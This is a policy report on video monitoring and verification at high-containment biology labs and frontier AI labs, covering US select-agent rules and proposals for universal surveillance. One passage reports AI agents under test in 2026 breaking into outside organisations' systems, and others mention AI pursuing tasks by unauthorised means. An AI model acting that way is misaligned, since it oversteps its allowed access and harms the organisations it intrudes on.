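# Video monitoring and verification of high-risk biology and AI laboratories

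## What is laboratory monitoring meant to prevent?

Laboratory monitoring means collecting information about what happens at a research site, using cameras, sensors, electronic logs or an observer in the room. Some writers on catastrophic risk propose default video monitoring for laboratories that could cause a pandemic or build a dangerous AI system. Operators would have to film continually as a condition of doing the work, even if no one suspected the staff of wrongdoing. Biological and AI laboratories have little in common physically, and biology has a longer history of rules and known failures.

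### Biological laboratories

Biologists sort laboratories into four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria*, from the US public health agency CDC, ranks the levels by how much they protect staff, the environment and the surrounding community. BSL-1 laboratories handle well-understood microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 is for agents that infect people through cuts, splashes or swallowing, and it adds limited access, warning signs and enclosed cabinets for work that might release droplets. BSL-3 is for agents that might infect workers through the air and cause serious or fatal disease. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen High-containment Laboratory Governance*, a paper from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, gives West Nile virus and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis as examples. BSL-4 is for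 the most dangerous agents, such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses. BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories are called high-containment laboratories.

Much of the protection at these two levels comes from the building. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a BSL-3 laboratory as physically separate from other work, with double-door entry, filters on the air system and lower air pressure inside than out, so that air leaks inward. A BSL-4 laboratory may add back-up power, treatment of its liquid waste and pressurised suits. Staff at both levels diagnose infections and study how pathogens work in order to develop drugs, vaccines and tests. Lentzos and Koblentz (2021) found in *59 Labs Around World Handle the Deadliest Pathogens* that government public-health institutions ran about 60% of BSL-4 laboratories, and universities and biodefence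 agencies about 20% each. Half of the 44 laboratories whose floor area they could establish were smaller than 200 square metres. According to Global BioLabs (2023), the mapping project that Lentzos and Koblentz lead, about three-quarters of operating BSL-4 laboratories were in cities.

A biosafety level describes a room and how people work in it. A separate scale, the risk group, grades the pathogen. The two usually match, but according to the trade magazine Lab Manager, a local risk assessment can call for a higher biosafety level than the pathogen alone would suggest, because some procedures are more hazardous than others. A list of high-containment buildings is therefore only a rough guide to where the riskiest experiments take place.

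There is also no reliable list of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. In the newest worldwide count, published in 2025 from 2024 data, Muluneh and colleagues found 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries and 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries. Garbuglia and colleagues place 47.1% of the BSL-3 sites, or roughly 1,650, in the United States. Other counts of BSL-4 laboratories are much lower. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported 43. Global BioLabs counted 69 in 2023, including sites under construction or planned, according to The Japan Times; Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023) gave 51 from the same project. SIPRI presents the difference between 69 and 110 as growth since 2023, but the figures come from different projects, and the difference probably reflects counting methods more than new construction.

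The growth is clear over a longer period. The United States had two BSL-4 laboratories before 1990, according to *Oversight Without Obstruction* (2008), and after September 2001 its institutions built, began or planned ten more. Counts still differed in 2008, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported five BSL-4 laboratories in the country and the Federation of American Scientists listed twelve, some of them unfinished or unconfirmed.

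BSL-3 laboratories are even harder to count, partly because many ordinary hospital laboratories work at that level. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found no comprehensive list and traced the laboratories through scientific papers instead. Only 27% of the BSL-3 laboratories in the 2025 count had any public information about their location or the pathogens they study. According to RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025), no international rule obliges a country to report even its BSL-4 laboratories. Regulators would therefore have to find the dangerous laboratories before they could enforce a rule that all of them film their work.

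### AI laboratories

An AI laboratory here means an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The risk is that a finished system might help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks, or might pursue a task by means that its operators never authorised. Some of that risk involves biology. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the policy institute GovAI, argues that AI is making advanced biological work easier and leading more people to attempt it, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training.

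AI laboratories have no official equivalent of the biosafety levels that rank biological laboratories. In 2023 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, created AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on them, but these rate an AI system and the company's safeguards around it, not a particular room.

A biologist, or a robot that a biologist has set up, has to handle a pathogen somewhere, but AI development may have no particular room in which to put cameras. Researchers decide what to train, and how, in offices or at home, and the code sits on servers that they can reach from almost anywhere. The training runs on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres that the researchers may never enter, sometimes in another country or owned by another company. The chips and the processing they supply are called compute. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone with sufficient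 access can copy.

### Four ways to fail

Laboratory risk specialists distinguish biosafety, which guards against accidental exposure or release, from biosecurity, which guards against deliberate misuse. This distinction is too coarse for deciding who should do the monitoring, because misuse by one employee, by a whole institution and by a government call for different monitors.

Laboratory monitoring is meant to prevent accidents, most of which are minor. US laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013). Eleven involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread further. But accidents can also cause large outbreaks. Garbuglia and colleagues link expired disinfectant to the 2019 *Brucella* outbreak at a veterinary institute in Lanzhou, China,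 for which health officials had reported 10,528 cases by the end of November 2020. They also cite a study of 309 incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021, which traced 69.3% to procedural errors by staff. The true number of accidents is probably higher than the number reported, since many countries do not require laboratories to report them.

An employer is well placed to watch for accidents because it wants to avoid them and knows how the work should be done. In 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory contaminated a culture of a mild bird flu strain with the highly dangerous H5N1 and sent it to a US Department of Agriculture laboratory, where staff discovered the mistake. Better internal checks at the CDC could have caught it before the culture was shipped. The equivalent accident in AI is a system causing harm its developers did not intend, as when AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic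 broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026.

**Theft or misuse by an insider.** An insider has authorised access and abuses it. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax mailings to a scientist at a US Army laboratory. At an AI company, the equivalent might be an engineer who copies model weights for a foreign buyer. GovAI's researchers consider misuse rarer than accidents but often more severe, and they note that some precautions help prevent both, such as tracking dangerous materials and restricting access to them. The employer also has good reason to watch for theft, since it would be a victim. But the insider may be the person who runs the freezer inventory or reviews the footage, which is one argument for outside vetting. In the United States, people must pass an FBI risk assessment before they can work with select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates as severe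 threats. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported that it denied access to 18 people in 2024.

**A forbidden project run by the institution.** A laboratory director could approve a prohibited experiment and have staff carry it out as ordinary work, with proper passes and suits. Any recording would belong to the director. The experiment can be prohibited even if the pathogen is legal to hold. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* reported in July 2026 on a US policy that judges research by its possible consequences, whereas older rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. An AI company could similarly train a system beyond a limit it had promised to respect.

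An institution cannot credibly clear itself of such a charge, and it has incentives to stay silent even about lesser matters. When a worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella* in the laboratory in 2006, the law required the university to tell the CDC, but it did not do so until the following year. Detecting this kind of failure requires an outside monitor that does not depend on the institution for its information.

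One purpose of laboratory monitoring is to prevent **a state from breaking an agreement**. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, and secretly enlarged its weapons programme. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was an accident inside that programme. A Soviet regulator could not have reassured other countries, because it would have answered to the government under suspicion. Only foreign or international inspectors could have reassured them, but the convention has no mechanism for verifying compliance, as SIPRI notes. If two governments agreed to limit the training of AI systems, each would have the same difficulty trusting the other's assurances.

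### Monitoring, verification and the sites nobody lists

The difference between monitoring and verification is central to the Soviet case. Monitoring collects information, and verification uses it to judge whether a party is keeping a rule or an agreement. Recording a scientist taking a tube from a freezer is monitoring. To verify from that recording that the laboratory made no prohibited virus, an inspector would also have to know what was in the tube, have grounds to believe that nobody had altered the footage, and rule out the same work in a room without a camera. A laboratory can monitor itself constantly without enabling outsiders to verify anything, particularly since high-containment laboratories rarely open their digital records to external review, according to SIPRI.

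Cameras can show what happens at declared sites, which operators have disclosed to the monitoring body, but they cannot rule out undeclared sites, which operators have concealed from it. When the suspect is a state, the most important question is whether it has an undeclared site. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to name their high-containment laboratories in annual reports, but around 40% of them submit nothing in a given year, and some of those that do report keep the contents from the public. Many laboratories are unlisted only because no one has asked them to register or because their government lacks the staff to keep a register, which makes it harder to tell which unlisted sites are deliberately hidden.

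Monitoring can help before, during or after an incident. A camera can deter people who know about it and believe that somebody will look at the recording and expose them. Deterrence does little against honest mistakes. Detection requires a person or a program to notice the event while there is still time to act, for example by isolating an exposed technician before she goes home, or by cutting a network connection before a copy of an AI model's weights has left the building. Later investigation depends less on the people watching and more on the archive, which must cover the right place and period and survive until someone needs it.

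An investigation can establish who was responsible for an outbreak or clear a laboratory that did nothing wrong, but it cannot stop a virus that is already spreading. The origin of the virus behind COVID-19 remains in dispute, and RAND's commentary treats a laboratory source as plausible but unproven. Complete and trustworthy records from the laboratories under suspicion might have narrowed that dispute considerably, though they would not have prevented the pandemic.

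### Who could do the watching

The employer is closest to the work. In US biomedical research, employers do much of their oversight through institutional biosafety committees, local panels that review proposed experiments. NIH, the main US funder of this research, has proposed a draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) that would strengthen these committees and extend the rules they apply from genetic engineering to all biological hazards. That should help prevent accidents and perhaps misuse by insiders, but the committees would still not be independent of the institutions that house them.

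A national regulator is more independent of the laboratory and has the force of law, but its inspectors are seldom on site. US inspectors carried out 196 inspections of select-agent sites in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025), and some such inspections are unannounced. Between visits, the regulator relies largely on the laboratory's own records and incident reports, and the laboratory may forget or choose not to report an incident. Many countries have much less oversight. According to SIPRI, 131 of the 143 countries with BSL-3 laboratories in the 2025 mapping study had no national guidance on overseeing dual-use research, which has both legitimate and harmful applications, although some may have internal rules that are not public.

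Foreign inspectors are the natural way to address distrust between states. They work routinely under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but biology has no equivalent inspection body, and inspectors can enter a laboratory only with the host's consent.

Finally, the public includes journalists, neighbours and independent researchers. They have no right to enter laboratories, but they have found things that official monitors missed. The Texas A&M infection came to light only after an outside group requested documents. Live footage from a pathogen laboratory would be of little use to most of the public and could considerably help a thief, so they are more likely to contribute by reading inspection reports than by watching video.

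## Which biology laboratories already film their work?

American biosecurity specialists argued about filming laboratory work in 2008, after the FBI accused Bruce Ivins of mailing anthrax letters in 2001. The letters killed five people, according to Texas A&M University's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). Ivins was a researcher at USAMRIID, the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in the summer of 2008, and the case never went to trial.

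In Katsnelson's *How to fix biosecurity?*, an article in The Scientist, the Rutgers University microbiologist Richard Ebright said that the mailings would "in all likelihood" not have happened if laboratories like Ivins's had had video monitoring of the workspace and a two-person rule in 2001. The rule forbids anyone to work alone with dangerous material. Boston University had just announced both measures for a BSL-4 laboratory it was building, along with iris scans and psychological tests.

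Ebright was talking about cameras over the workbench, which record at least some of what a scientist does there. A camera at a door or perimeter fence records who came in and when, and an authorised scientist like Ivins would have walked past it every working day without arousing suspicion.

Ebright's claim is hard to assess. It assumes that the FBI correctly identified Ivins as the attacker, since cameras at Fort Detrick could not have stopped someone who got the anthrax elsewhere. The cameras would also have helped only if someone had recognised the theft on screen, or if Ivins had believed that someone might. And because Ebright paired video with a second person in the room, his claim does not show what video alone would have achieved.

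Ebright was more worried about BSL-3 laboratories than about BSL-4, which he considered a tiny part of the problem. He pointed to some 400 BSL-3 laboratories, with about 15,000 staff, where most people with access to agents such as anthrax worked. (The newer figure of roughly 1,650 BSL-3 sites in the United States is probably much higher because it includes laboratories that hold no select agents.) In 2008 each institution wrote its own security plan, and either the CDC or the Department of Agriculture approved it. Ebright said the only specific physical requirement was a lock on the laboratory door. He wanted Congress to legislate, but a CDC spokesman said the agency had no plans to tighten the rules.

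The Galveston National Laboratory in Texas had cameras on everyone entering and leaving, and in some of its workspaces. Joan Nichols, who was in charge of containment policy there, doubted that more rules would help. She said laboratories already had so many monitoring systems that another layer would add little oversight. She also opposed a two-person rule because she thought it would pressure researchers to rush.

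Gigi Kwik Gronvall, of the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, wanted evidence that a security measure worked before anyone imposed it. The Government Accountability Office had just rated security as poor at two of the country's five BSL-4 laboratories. Gronvall objected that the office had scored the laboratories against its own list of features without any analysis showing that laboratories needed them. She also expected surveillance to make recruitment harder, because the best scientists could work somewhere less closely watched.

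Debra Sharpe gave the most detailed account of a BSL-3 employer that filmed its staff. She was director of compliance and security at the Southern Research Institute, a contract research organisation with BSL-3 laboratories in Maryland and Alabama. In 2004 the institute accidentally shipped live anthrax to a children's hospital research centre in California. It suspended its work, reviewed its procedures and adopted round-the-clock guards, cameras in the workspaces and a two-person rule. Although an accident led to these measures, they would apply equally well to theft.

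Sharpe agreed with Ebright that video throughout a facility was relatively cheap and could do a lot of good. She had an interest in saying so, as president of a new company that advised laboratories on security. But she said many facilities could not afford a major security overhaul. Running a high-containment laboratory cost far more over time than building it, and no federal fund paid for the upkeep. Academic researchers also resisted the paperwork and surveillance. She thought security could never be complete, because anyone who really wanted to take a select agent out of a BSL-3 laboratory could do it.

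Ebright said that few BSL-3 laboratories had cameras in their workspaces. This was an expert's impression, and Katsnelson cites no survey to support it.

### The BSL-4 directors choose video

The directors of all the major BSL-4 laboratories in the United States met in 2008 to discuss a proposed two-person security rule, which would have required one person to watch whenever another was working in the laboratory. *Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on BioSafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* (LeDuc, Holbrook and colleagues, 2009) reports their conclusions.

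All the BSL-4 laboratories already had remote-controlled cameras that could follow a person through the lab. Staff could point them at particular rooms or freezers and set them to record continuously or only when triggered by a motion detector or an electronic lock. Security and laboratory staff watched from outside and could start the emergency procedure if a worker collapsed or did something suspicious. Most sites could store the images indefinitely.

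The freezers that held select agents usually had a lock that recorded who had opened them, and footage from a nearby camera could show that person at the freezer. LeDuc and colleagues described the combination as an accurate, complete and potentially permanent record of who had gained access to the pathogens. That would help an investigator narrow down a list of suspects, although knowing who opened a freezer does not establish what they took or what they did with it.

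The directors objected to making someone put on a pressurised suit and enter the laboratory only to satisfy the rule. People already worked side by side on most days, which the directors accepted, so the rule would require an extra person mostly in the evenings, at weekends and on holidays, or when one project finished earlier in the day than another. The person working would feel pressure to finish quickly, and the observer would be exposed to the hazard for no scientific purpose. LeDuc and colleagues cited research on human error, according to which time pressure, stress, distraction and interruption often precede mistakes.

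They did want a second person present for working on ladders, moving heavy objects, training new staff and handling animals, especially primates. The second person is there to help, for example by lifting a crate or freeing someone from an animal's grip, which a camera cannot do.

The directors concluded that video was cheaper and more efficient than a compulsory observer, gave better assurance that staff were handling pathogens properly, and made the laboratory safer and more secure. This was their consensus about their own laboratories, and nobody had compared errors, thefts or costs between laboratories with cameras and laboratories with paired workers. The directors had already paid for the cameras but would have had to find staff for a second post. For independent support, they cited an assessment from the Center for Biosecurity, where Gronvall worked.

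Their safety record could not show which arrangement prevented more failures either, because there were so few to count. LeDuc and colleagues reported no clinical infections and no harmful escapes in more than 30 years. The argument about rushing is plausible, and Nichols had made it too, but she and LeDuc both worked at Galveston, so her agreement adds little independent support.

The Government Accountability Office's poor marks are consistent with the directors' account because its assessment dealt with perimeter security, meaning fences and entrances. A laboratory with poor cameras at its gate can still have excellent ones around its freezers.

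### Filming the procedure at the CDC

In 2014 the CDC tested a camera for a narrower purpose. That June, staff at a CDC laboratory had sent out anthrax samples without using any of the approved methods for killing the bacteria, potentially endangering scores of federal employees. The same laboratory had sent out improperly treated anthrax material in 2006. Scientific American's *New Tracking Technologies Aim to Prevent Sloppy Handling at U.S. Biolabs* describes how the agency responded.

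Jim Pirkle, who directed one of the CDC's laboratory divisions, wanted a check on any step that depended on a single person doing the right thing. A computer scientist on his staff put a small time-lapse camera in a waterproof case and attached it to equipment such as the heating block used to kill bacteria. The worker started the camera, carried out the procedure, stopped the camera and pressed a button to send the footage to a supervisor, who could review an hour's work in a few minutes. This cost less than having a colleague stand and watch. The sample could leave the laboratory only after the supervisor had approved it.

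The safety group had considered ceiling surveillance cameras but rejected them because they would have been too far from the samples to show the necessary detail, and their large files would have taken so long to send that samples would have sat waiting for approval. This casts some doubt on the BSL-4 directors' claim that video gave better assurance of proper handling. The directors' cameras could follow a person around a room, but the CDC's group judged that checking whether someone had killed a culture required a camera close to the tube.

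Staff also accepted the camera more easily because its close view showed only hands and equipment. The manager of one 11-person laboratory said his team was fine with the camera.

Pirkle said that the system would have prevented both the anthrax incident and the shipment of bird flu contaminated with H5N1 earlier that year. His claim is more convincing for anthrax, because boiling it for ten minutes is an approved method and a supervisor can see on film whether a tube stayed in the heating block that long. Contamination of one flu strain with another might not be visible unless the camera caught the mistake that caused it.

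The CDC designed the system for honest staff, who had to start the recording themselves. Michael Bell, the official in charge of improving laboratory safety, said that nobody came to work planning to do something unsafe. That assumption is reasonable for preventing accidents, but a camera that staff must turn on themselves offers little protection against an insider who intends harm. The trial was also small, with six cameras planned at the start, and Scientific American reported on it at launch, before there were any results. Bell also planned to test tablets with time-stamped worksheets, on which staff would record how long they spent on each step.

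### What US law requires

US regulators used to let laboratories decide whether to use cameras. The National Select Agent Registry's *Security FAQ's* (2010) stated in December 2010 that the rules on select agents did not require cameras, and a copy of the Select Agent Program's *Security FAQ's* archived in 2012 gave the same answer.

In October 2011 the US government asked for comments on whether to rank select agents and toxins by their risk as terrorist weapons, and whether to vary the security requirements for the highest-risk ones. It revised the rules in October 2012 in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012). The highest-risk group is now called Tier 1 and includes the agents that cause anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox.

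The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on security lists four viruses for which laboratories must have surveillance cameras: the two forms of smallpox virus and two livestock viruses, foot-and-mouth disease virus and rinderpest virus. The detailed requirements are in two parts of the Code of Federal Regulations, both current to August 2026. These are *Select Agents and Toxins* (42 CFR part 73) and *Security*, which covers animal diseases. The table summarises them, along with the entry logs described in the program's *Security Plan Guidance* (2020).

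| Agents | Entrances | Stored material | Compulsory filming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most select agents, including the SARS virus and reconstructed 1918 influenza | Approved or escorted people only, with a log of every entry | Locked freezers or other secured containers | None |
| Tier 1, including anthrax and Ebola | Three barriers, one of them monitored; an intrusion alarm when the space is empty | Behind a final barrier that admits only approved people | None |
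| Smallpox | Four barriers, including a perimeter fence; guards and alarms | Tamper-evident storage for long-term stocks | Monitored closed-circuit television on storage locations |
| Foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest | Four barriers, including a fence or equivalent monitored day and night; armed guards | As for Tier 1 | Closed-circuit television, monitored and recorded day and night |

None of these rules clearly requires a camera over a workbench. The smallpox rule covers the places where the virus is stored and calls for someone to monitor the video, but it does not mention recording. The livestock rule requires both monitoring and recording but does not specify where the cameras should point.

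A laboratory that works with anthrax, as Ivins's did, can therefore comply with federal law without filming anyone. It must monitor one of its three barriers, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* for Tier 1 lists both video and checking card-reader logs as ways to do this. The intrusion alarm is meant for outsiders, and the rules do not require it while someone is in the room. To guard against insiders, the law relies mainly on employers knowing their staff. Employers must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards, train them to report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues, and approve in advance anyone who works outside normal hours. The guidance mentions a two-person rule for after-hours work only as an example of a policy a laboratory could adopt.

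The law requires an approved escort for anyone the government has not approved, such as a cleaner or repair worker, who might be able to reach a select agent. According to the 2020 guidance, the escort may do nothing else at the same time. A camera is not an acceptable substitute, and unlike an escort, it cannot stop a stranger from opening a freezer. This rule is compatible with the BSL-4 directors' position, since they wanted cameras to replace observers for scientists they had already vetted.

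The list of viruses that require cameras matches pandemic risk poorly. The SARS virus and reconstructed 1918 influenza can both spread from person to person through the air, but neither is on the camera list or even in Tier 1. The 2011 consultation was about ranking agents by bioterrorism risk, but a laboratory accident with SARS or 1918 influenza could be far worse than one with anthrax, which rarely passes between people. The livestock viruses are on the list even though they pose little or no danger to people, presumably because an outbreak could devastate farming.

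The rules are also vague about how long to keep footage. The old FAQ advised laboratories to review security video routinely and keep it long enough to support an investigation, giving 45 days as an example. The current FAQ suggests no period, and the two security regulations set none for the compulsory cameras. Forty-five days would be enough to investigate a vial found missing at the next stock check, but it would not have helped in the anthrax case, where the FBI made its accusation about seven years after the mailings.

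Legally required records must be kept much longer. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* tells laboratories to keep them for three years after the material is used up, destroyed or otherwise disposed of. A laboratory could in principle use video as one of these records, but the old FAQ called this very challenging. The footage had to be complete and unedited and contain everything the written record would, such as the identity of the person or the exact strain and quantity, so film of someone opening a freezer would not have qualified. Most laboratories therefore have good reason to rely on logs and inventories as their official record and to treat video as an extra.

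### Policy changes in 2025 and 2026

The select agent rules cover only listed organisms. The United States has no overarching biosafety law with enforceable penalties, and federal policy generally leaves out privately funded research unless it involves a select agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). This gap could be large, since a 2023 estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) put a quarter of US research on human pathogens in the private sector.

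In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which followed in July 2026, bans federal funding for the most dangerous of this work and sets up a review process for projects that might come close. Researchers must state in writing whether their project meets the definition, and their institution must certify the application. An independent body reviews the doubtful projects and may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern. If an approved experiment unexpectedly produces a prohibited result, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

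This process relies on documents and on the honesty of the people who write them. Approved projects need a plan for reducing risk, and the policy's examples of suitable safeguards include cybersecurity and limits on physical access to laboratories and materials. The examples do not include video, but the list is open-ended. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance, so one of them could still ask for cameras.

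NIH's draft biosafety policy would bind any institution that receives NIH money, even on projects NIH did not fund. NIH is taking comments on the draft until 19 October 2026 and has asked for views on enforcement, gaps in oversight and how to match oversight to risk. It has not specifically asked about video, but commenters could propose it in response to these questions.

The July 2026 US policy requires federally funded research in other countries to meet US oversight standards. But those standards require cameras for work with only four viruses, so a foreign laboratory studying almost any other pathogen could meet them without filming its work.

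## Should monitoring cover everyone, all dangerous laboratories, or only key domains?

A rule that covers four viruses is about as narrow as monitoring can be. The broadest proposal is to monitor everyone on Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) as a defence against inventions that would let individuals kill enormous numbers of people. Proposals between these extremes include tracking dangerous equipment instead of people, monitoring all high-containment laboratories, and monitoring only key domains, which are the narrow activities, materials or types of site thought to carry most of the catastrophic risk.

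### Monitoring everyone

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world gets far better at stopping individuals from committing terrible crimes, at getting states to cooperate, or both. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

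Some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that no punishment would deter them and that they make up more than one in a million people, which would mean more than 8,000 worldwide. They can do only limited damage as long as mass destruction remains difficult.

He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. No government could remove those materials from circulation, and some people would use them. A biological weapon could be much harder to make and still threaten civilisation, because a pathogen can spread. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could instead use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

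Bostrom argues that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with discoveries that allow individuals to kill hundreds of millions of people using readily available materials. In some scenarios, he adds, the system would have to exist before the discovery. He does not predict that anyone will make such a discovery. He also does not judge whether the surveillance would be worth having overall, since he leaves others to weigh most of the arguments against it, including the danger that a government would use it against its opponents.

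Weaker measures would fail in this scenario. If one scientist kept the discovery secret, another could make it again. Controls on materials would be useless if the materials were already everywhere, and the threat of prison would not stop someone willing to die. Changing people's motives would also help little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might reduce this type of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastating civilisation with a new technology would take one willing user or many thousands. Halving their number helps only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. If the number needed could lie anywhere in a range spanning three to six factors of ten, with each factor equally likely, the chance that it falls in that gap is about 5% to 10%.

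Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a possible system of universal surveillance. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, software would classify what the wearer was doing, and an officer would review anything suspicious and could send the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output. Whether it would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how much of the preparation a camera could see, and whether an observer could tell it from innocent activity. Telling them apart is hard in biology, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker may handle the same tubes in the same way.

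Even this system would not keep a state from breaking an agreement, one of the failures that laboratory monitoring is meant to prevent, because the state would control the surveillance on its own territory. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could as easily worsen conflict between states as reduce it. He therefore pairs it with global governance strong enough to restrain states and to force them to monitor their citizens if they refused, since a pandemic could start in a single unmonitored country.

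*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that universal surveillance is the best response even if the hypothesis is true. It argues that people who want to end the world for its own sake are few and probably not very capable, while a terrorist group with a political aim might accept a compromise. It also notes that terrible acts already seem feasible yet keep not happening. Perhaps they are harder than they look, attackers are less competent than people fear, or existing precautions work better than people realise. This offers some reassurance about present technology, but much less about a black ball, which by definition would be easy enough for a small, mediocre group to use successfully.

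Two of the author's other objections also apply to smaller systems. People who trust a surveillance system may neglect other precautions. And someone who wants to cause harm has a reason to seek a job inside the system, for example as a reviewer who could ignore an accomplice.

Vaccines or protective equipment could also defend against an easily made pathogen. If they were good enough, there would be less need for universal surveillance to catch every attacker. But they would have to reach most people before the attack, so inventing a vaccine would not be enough by itself.

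Bostrom's near-term advice is much more modest. He suggests that governments might begin by trying to "patch up particular domains" where black balls seem most likely to appear. They could track important biological materials and equipment, monitor scientists inside laboratories, check the backgrounds of staff in certain kinds of laboratory, and make suppliers find out more about their customers. They could also have a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does it.

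Bostrom expects these measures to help most in the early years of a dangerous technology. If using the technology initially requires specialised equipment and a biologist's training, the only people able to misuse it may work in one type of laboratory. Screening them could meaningfully reduce the risk and give governments a few years to prepare something more lasting. He warns that such protection covers only some scenarios and may be temporary. He therefore supports laboratory monitoring as a start, and differs from its other supporters mainly over whether it will remain enough.

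### Letting the public watch too

Other writers accept pervasive surveillance but do not want governments to have a monopoly on it. Under mutual transparency, ordinary people could also watch officials, companies and one another. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen cites an early statement of the idea, David Brin's *The Transparent Society* (1998), and a 2008 reply in which the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the idea a myth.

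*Petapixel cameras won't exist soon* (2026), an online essay, describes the extreme version, in which everyone is on a public livestream at all hours. The most urgent aim is to enforce a pause in AI development. Governments can already monitor chip factories and data centres, but citizens learn only what their governments choose to release. If a government were hurrying to build a superhuman AI system, its own monitoring would not restrain it. The same is true of a state biological weapons programme, and this is a real weakness in any system that reports only to the state.

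The author considers whether citizens could monitor from abroad, using cameras that the government under observation could not confiscate. The author estimates that recognising faces from 10,000 kilometres away would require a camera with a million billion pixels, which engineers are unlikely to build within ten years. A commenter pointed out that the width of a lens or mirror limits the detail it can resolve, however many pixels the camera has. A telescope would have to be about 500 metres wide to make out details of 3 millimetres from 2,500 kilometres. The standard formula (1.22 times the wavelength of visible light, times the distance, divided by the size of the detail) gives roughly 508 metres.

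Outdoor cameras also cannot show the work inside a laboratory. The public could watch it only if a government were willing to require indoor cameras, or if an operator with nothing to hide installed them voluntarily.

To address distrust of recordings, some advocates propose filming the same event with sealed cameras from several manufacturers, each of which would immediately sign and time-stamp its recording in several places. A forger would then have to falsify all the recordings consistently, along with any evidence of the surrounding circumstances. This would be a good defence against doctored footage but would do much less about missing footage, because someone running a prohibited project can work in a room without cameras.

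The public is also a poor audience for some of the footage. Film of dangerous experiments could teach the methods to the people Bostrom worries about, and most viewers could not tell a prohibited experiment from a permitted one. Even a viewer who recognised an attack would need someone with the power to stop it. Mutual transparency is more useful for exposing institutions or governments that break their promises, because they usually care about being found out and the evidence might be a building, a delivery or a large electricity supply, none of which reveals dangerous methods.

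Nielsen proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance" as a way to make surveillance acceptable without publishing everything. It would come with very strong guarantees that it detects catastrophic threats and leaves people's liberties at least as good as they are now. He considers surveillance more naturally a monopoly than computing is and sees this as an advantage, while the transparency writers see the monopoly as the problem.

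### Watching equipment instead of people

In *Surveil things, not people* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes directing surveillance at objects rather than people. He fears, much as Bostrom does, that one person's share of humanity's resources may eventually be enough to destroy the world easily. He had already argued in *Handling destructive technology* (2016) that learning to control AI systems would only postpone the need for global coordination, though he still thought the work valuable.

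A scheme credited to the same author shows how control of objects could work. Technology available in 2016 counts as basic, and people can use it however they like. Anything newer counts as advanced, and people have considerable but not complete freedom to use it.

The law then requires everyone who makes an advanced object to tag it. A tagged object is one under some form of control, which need not involve a label or a chip. Anything made with a tagged object must also be tagged, so that control passes from a machine to its products. The controls must ensure that tagged objects are not much more useful than basic ones to someone who wants to destroy things.

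The crudest way to do this is to give one government agency custody of every advanced object. Someone who builds an advanced machine hands it over and receives a title to it. The title-holder tells the agency how to use the machine, and the agency complies unless that use would be destructive or would weaken the agency's control. Title-holders pay for the protection, so the owner of a factory in Nevada, for example, would pay the agency to guard the site.

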